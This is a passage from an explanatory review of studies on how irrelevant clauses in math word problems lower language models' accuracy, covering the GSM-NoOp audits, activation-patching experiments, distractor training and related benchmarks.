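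The clauses that GPT-5.5 accepted include a 15 percent discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. Another mentions that four boys are siblings of some of the girls. The models nearly always ignored clauses like these, which is evidence against the strongest form of the pattern-matching account. If GPT-4o multiplied whenever it read about a discount, a discount that doesn't apply should have misled it too.

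Some of the rejected clauses were defective. In one, officials review three of a basketball player's baskets and confirm that they were worth two points instead of three. This plausibly changes the total, so a model that used the information could be right and the official answer wrong. Mistakes like this in the questions Claude wrote would have made the models look worse on the full set than they were.

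But GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that some items "last month" were on sale for €12 each. Most readers would probably see that an old sale price doesn't affect what the items cost today. The clause resembles the one about inflation in Liam's problem, where o1-preview's answer was hard to justify. The filter may therefore have removed the most misleading clauses along with the ambiguous ones. The auditors were also language models. If the same clauses mislead both the auditors and the models under test, the auditors will tend to label those clauses ambiguous, and the drop in accuracy will disappear from the remaining problems whether or not the mistakes were reasonable.

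A second auditor, Claude Opus, accepted 36 percent of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, two auditors with such different acceptance rates could not have scored above about 0.4, so they may have disagreed mainly about how strict to be. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude accepted, which makes it less likely that the result depends on GPT-5.5's strictness. Both auditors may still share the weaknesses of the models they were checking.

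With 117 problems, each mistake lowers a score by almost a point, so the study could have missed a small effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed a drop close to GPT-4o's original 32 points. The team regard the similar drop on their unfiltered problems as a sign that Apple's clauses were much like theirs. That is reasonable but indirect evidence, since two sets of clauses can cause equally many errors for different reasons. Qu and Gomes, who selected and spot-checked their clauses by hand, still found a drop. The LessWrong team did not test the small open models, so their results don't explain why Phi-3-mini lost more than three quarters of its accuracy.

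### How people handle such problems

Neither Apple nor the LessWrong team tested people, although both sides make assumptions about what people would do. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a grade-school student with real understanding to vary as much as the models did when only the names changed. The Star's *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024) attributes to the researchers the broader claim that schoolchildren are much better at spotting irrelevant details. By contrast, *ChatGPT's Name Bias and Apple's Findings on AI's Lack of Reasoning* mentions a suggestion that irrelevant statements in calculus problems mislead many college freshmen, but gives no data.

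Education researchers have studied related questions for decades. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites work by Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs on the skills that predict performance on word problems with and without irrelevant information. In the best-known example of children misusing numbers, researchers in France around 1980 told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36.

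Educators have explained the captain problem in much the same two ways. Some say children manipulate numbers without thinking about what they mean. Others say children have learned, correctly, that a teacher's question nearly always has an answer and that the numbers in it are there for a reason. The children's mistake shows that people can also use irrelevant numbers in calculations, but the captain problem has no correct numerical answer, so it can't show how often people would miscount Oliver's kiwis.

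Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same No-Op problems as the models, presented to some as exam questions and to others as ordinary requests. If most people used a clause in an ordinary request but ignored it in an exam, that would support the argument from Grice. If they ignored it in both, a model's use of it would be harder to call reasonable. The LessWrong team published their problems and the auditors' verdicts, so other researchers could check whether people label the same clauses ambiguous as GPT-5.5 did.

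## Later experiments on controls, model internals and training

In September 2026, Qu and Gomes, computer scientists at Cornell University, studied which feature of a No-Op clause causes the errors and where in a model's processing they begin. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. They repeated most of the work on two smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B.

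### Length, numbers and meaning

A No-Op clause makes a problem longer, usually adds a number, and seems to affect the calculation. The Apple study did not measure these effects separately. For each No-Op clause, Qu and Gomes therefore wrote a filler clause that uses the same number in a neutral description. They padded the shorter of the two clauses with phrases such as "as noted" until the lengths matched. They also wrote a digit-free filler, which replaces the number with a word such as "some". To give an invented example, the filler in the kiwi problem could be "Oliver's basket has 5 birds painted on it", and the digit-free filler "Oliver's basket has some birds painted on it".

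These are the accuracies, in percent, when the models wrote out their working:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Digit-free filler | Filler with a number | No-Op clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.9 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 55.6 |

Each column after the first adds one feature. For Llama, the extra length lowered accuracy by about 1 point, the stray number by another 4, and the meaning of the clause by another 12. Meaning also accounted for most of the drop in the other two models, about 23 of Gemma's 30 points and 13 or 14 of Qwen's 16.

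Models did worse with the No-Op clause than with the filler, so they were not simply putting every number they saw into the calculation. But the irrelevant number alone caused some errors, and these are hard to defend as a sensible reading of the question, since a neutral description gives a reader little reason to calculate anything. The clause's meaning had a larger effect, which fits both sides of the dispute, because a model would react to what a clause seems to say whether it was matching familiar phrases or guessing why the questioner mentioned it.

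Qu and Gomes checked their clauses by hand but, unlike the LessWrong team, did not have auditors sort them by ambiguity. A few clauses may have had a large effect. Llama answered about 1,100 of the 5,000 No-Op problems incorrectly, and Qu and Gomes analyzed 720 failures in which its working used the number from the clause. All 720 came from 37 templates, each with its own clause. (The experiments seem to have used all 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, although one caption gives the number as 50.) The clauses in those 37 templates could be the most ambiguous or simply the most distracting. Qu and Gomes have published their datasets, so other researchers can check the clauses for ambiguity.

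The experiment also included GSM-Symbolic-P1, in which the added clause is needed to solve the problem. With written working, Llama scored 91.2 percent on P1, so a clause it had to use lowered its accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with 17 for a clause it had to ignore. When Qu and Gomes told the model to answer without any working, P1 became harder than the No-Op problems. Llama solved 24.1 percent of the ordinary problems, 14.0 percent of those with a No-Op clause and 6.8 percent of P1. Written working therefore removed most of the loss from an extra step, but was less effective against an irrelevant clause.

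### Why Gemma lost 30 points instead of 57

Gemma-2-9B is in both studies. Its accuracy fell by 30 points between GSM-Symbolic and the new No-Op problems, but by 57 points in the Apple paper. At least three differences in the set-up could explain this:

- The clauses are different. Apple's may have been more misleading, more ambiguous or both.
- Apple's prompt contained eight worked examples, and Qu and Gomes used none. Eight solutions that use every relevant-looking number might encourage a model to do the same with the next question.
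- Qu and Gomes used each model's own chat format, with an opening message describing it as a chatbot capable of arithmetic.

The original figure may also be wrong, because it is one of the duplicated scores in the Apple paper's results table. If it belongs to the base version of Gemma2-9b, the two studies tested different models. Qu and Gomes did not change these factors one at a time. Adding Apple's eight examples to the new prompt would be an easy way to start. Until someone tests the factors separately, neither 57 nor 30 points is a good estimate of how much an irrelevant clause lowers this model's accuracy in general.

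### Where the error enters

Llama-3.3-70B processes text in 80 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect the answer. A researcher runs the model on two similar questions, copies the numbers for one question at a chosen layer, pastes them over the corresponding numbers for the other, and lets the model continue. If the answer changes, the pasted numbers still carried information that later layers used. If it stays the same, the model had already extracted the information it needed from the question in earlier layers.

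Qu and Gomes collected 346 pairs in which Llama solved a problem with the filler but failed the same problem with the No-Op clause. They replaced the model's internal state for the No-Op question with its state for the filler question, one layer at a time, and had the model write a new solution. On their scale, 0 means the swap had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the probability of the correct answer. The score was about 1 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.10 by layer 36, so the harm from the clause becomes fixed somewhere between those two layers.

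To interpret this, Qu and Gomes examined what the model normally does in those layers. They made the same kind of swap between ordinary problems and their P1 versions, which need one more operation, and the effect again fell steeply between layers 22 and 36. When they swapped two versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39, then dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. The model was evidently still taking numbers from the question after it had settled which operations to use. Qu and Gomes conclude that Llama removes names and other story details by layer 22, chooses its operations by layer 36, inserts the numbers at layer 40 and calculates after that. On this account, a No-Op clause causes the model to choose the wrong operations. Judging by its text alone, o1-mini's answer to the kiwi problem also looks like this kind of mistake.

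Qu and Gomes then looked for the components responsible. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from some words to others. In each faulty solution, they found the first sentence in which Llama used the number from the irrelevant clause. They scored the heads in layers 23 to 36 by whether the information each head took from the clause made the opening of that sentence more or less likely. For 134 heads, it made the opening less likely. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 percent of the failures, while doubling the output of 135 random heads from other layers corrected 19 percent.

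That difference is large, but it does not yet show that doubling repairs the model. Qu and Gomes report the effect of doubling only on problems the model had failed, and any correct answers that became wrong would reduce the benefit. If there were none, accuracy would rise from 78 to about 89 percent. They also do not mention testing the chosen heads on a separate set of problems. The gains were much smaller in the other models, at 31 percent against 22 for random heads in Gemma and 26 against 21 in Qwen. Both differences were within the margins of error.

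The scores are also a poor guide to what each head does. Another 163 heads made the faulty sentence more likely, yet doubling them corrected 33 percent of Llama's failures. Qu and Gomes acknowledge that the score measures only a head's direct effect on one word, whereas doubling changes everything the head does throughout the solution. With these 163 heads switched off, Llama solved only 6 percent of the ordinary problems it had previously solved. With both groups off it solved 2 percent, compared with 98 percent when the researchers switched off random heads instead. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, read 60 failures for each condition. They agreed that 91 percent of the failures without the two groups involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10 percent with random heads off. The heads are therefore important for choosing operations in general, and do not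 form a special circuit for dealing with distractions.

### Does this refute pattern matching?

Qu and Gomes argue that distraction corrupts one stage of an otherwise orderly reasoning process. This counts against the idea that a model matches a problem's wording to a memorized solution and copies it out. By layer 22, simple classifiers trained on Llama's internal state could no longer detect the story's names and objects but could still detect the arithmetic operators, so the model evidently represents something more abstract than the text.

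But Mirzadeh and colleagues had already allowed for pattern matching at this more abstract level. If Llama had learned that "discount" usually means multiplication, it would presumably apply that association when choosing its operations, and the error would arise between layers 22 and 36. The error would arise there too if the model read the problem as saying that Oliver wanted only full-sized kiwis, because subtraction would then be one of the operations it chose. The error's location therefore doesn't distinguish pattern matching from a reasonable misreading either.

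A more informative experiment would examine how the model makes the choice. Researchers could compare a discount that applies to a purchase with one that expired last year and one that requires a larger order. If the same heads pushed toward multiplication in all three cases, that would support the pattern-matching account. If their output depended on whether the discount applied, the model would be using more than the word "discount".

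### Training on distractors

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple doubted that fine-tuning would help, but they based this on a test that did not include irrelevant clauses. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested training on problems that did include them, using GSM-DC ("Grade School Math with Distracting Context"), a benchmark in which a program generates both the problems and the distractions.

The program starts with a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and picks a path through it that leads to the answer. It then adds quantities that the solution doesn't need and turns everything into sentences. In one example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets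 on Engineering Campus, which is irrelevant under any reading. This avoids the dispute about ambiguity, but the prose is very unnatural. Only the remainder after division by 5 is kept in calculations, so 4 × 4 gives 1.

The main measure is step accuracy, the share of solutions in which every step is correct and none uses an unneeded quantity. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 26 percent with one distractor to 2 percent with fifteen, and xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43 to 19 percent. The models' final answers were correct considerably more often, so a user would have received wrong answers less often than these figures suggest.

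For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used only Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. They trained copies of it on 30,000 problems each, with up to 15 steps and different amounts of distraction, and tested them on new problems. The table gives step accuracy in percent:

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors |
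|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Moderate number | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

On problems of familiar length, training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy without reducing it on problems that had none, so the model had not simply learned to discard information. Fine-tuning can teach even a small model to ignore the kinds of distractors it was trained on.

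On longer problems, training with many distractors raised accuracy by only about 5 points, and training with few or a moderate number lowered it. Yang and colleagues raised the best score from 18.6 to 24.2 percent by having a second model rate partial solutions so that the first could pursue the most promising ones. Length was also a serious obstacle in itself, since none of the trained models reached 20 percent even on long problems with no distractors.

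The problems that Yang and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" differed from the training problems only in length. The same program wrote the distractors for both, in the same style. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model trained to ignore irrelevant supermarkets would also ignore the size of kiwis or last year's prices. It contradicts the claim that fine-tuning can never help, but is consistent with Mirzadeh and colleagues' narrower doubt about whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of distraction.

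### Easy questions with small changes

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 97 well-known puzzles that they had made trivial by changing as little text as possible. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Proving that they can never all become the same color takes some mathematics. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon.

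OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 percent of the original puzzles and 74.2 percent of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 62.9 percent, and GPT-4o's from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. About a fifth of o1's answers to the easy versions were wrong because they almost exactly reproduced the solution to the original puzzle.

For 64 of the easy puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made versions with the same logic but a different story, such as one with football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models tested did better on these, GPT-4o by 19 points and o3 by 5. This is more direct evidence of reliance on memorized solutions than anything in GSM-NoOp, because the models could often handle the logic once the text no longer resembled a famous puzzle. But the effect was weak in o3, the strongest model. Its 5-point gain amounts to about three answers, and on this subset it did slightly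 better on the easy puzzles than on the originals.

A separate test in the same study added irrelevant sentences to longer word problems involving several irrelevant people. With four such people, adding 60 irrelevant sentences reduced the share of problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved in at least one of five attempts from 65 to 25 percent, and o1's share from 40 to 25 percent. Each figure comes from only 20 problems, so o1's drop amounts to three problems.

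Farajtabar's 2024 statement that the Apple team had found no evidence of formal reasoning does not describe the AI systems of 2026. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Both proofs are available in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the Riemann proof is correct.

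Models of the same period still make occasional mistakes on elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test of such questions that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The test's 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. The highest score under that requirement was 92.4 percent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

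Repetition alone would produce much of that fall. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so models fail the exam's questions more often than they fail easy questions in general. And 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, on tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. Those tasks have little to do with choosing the right operation in a word problem.
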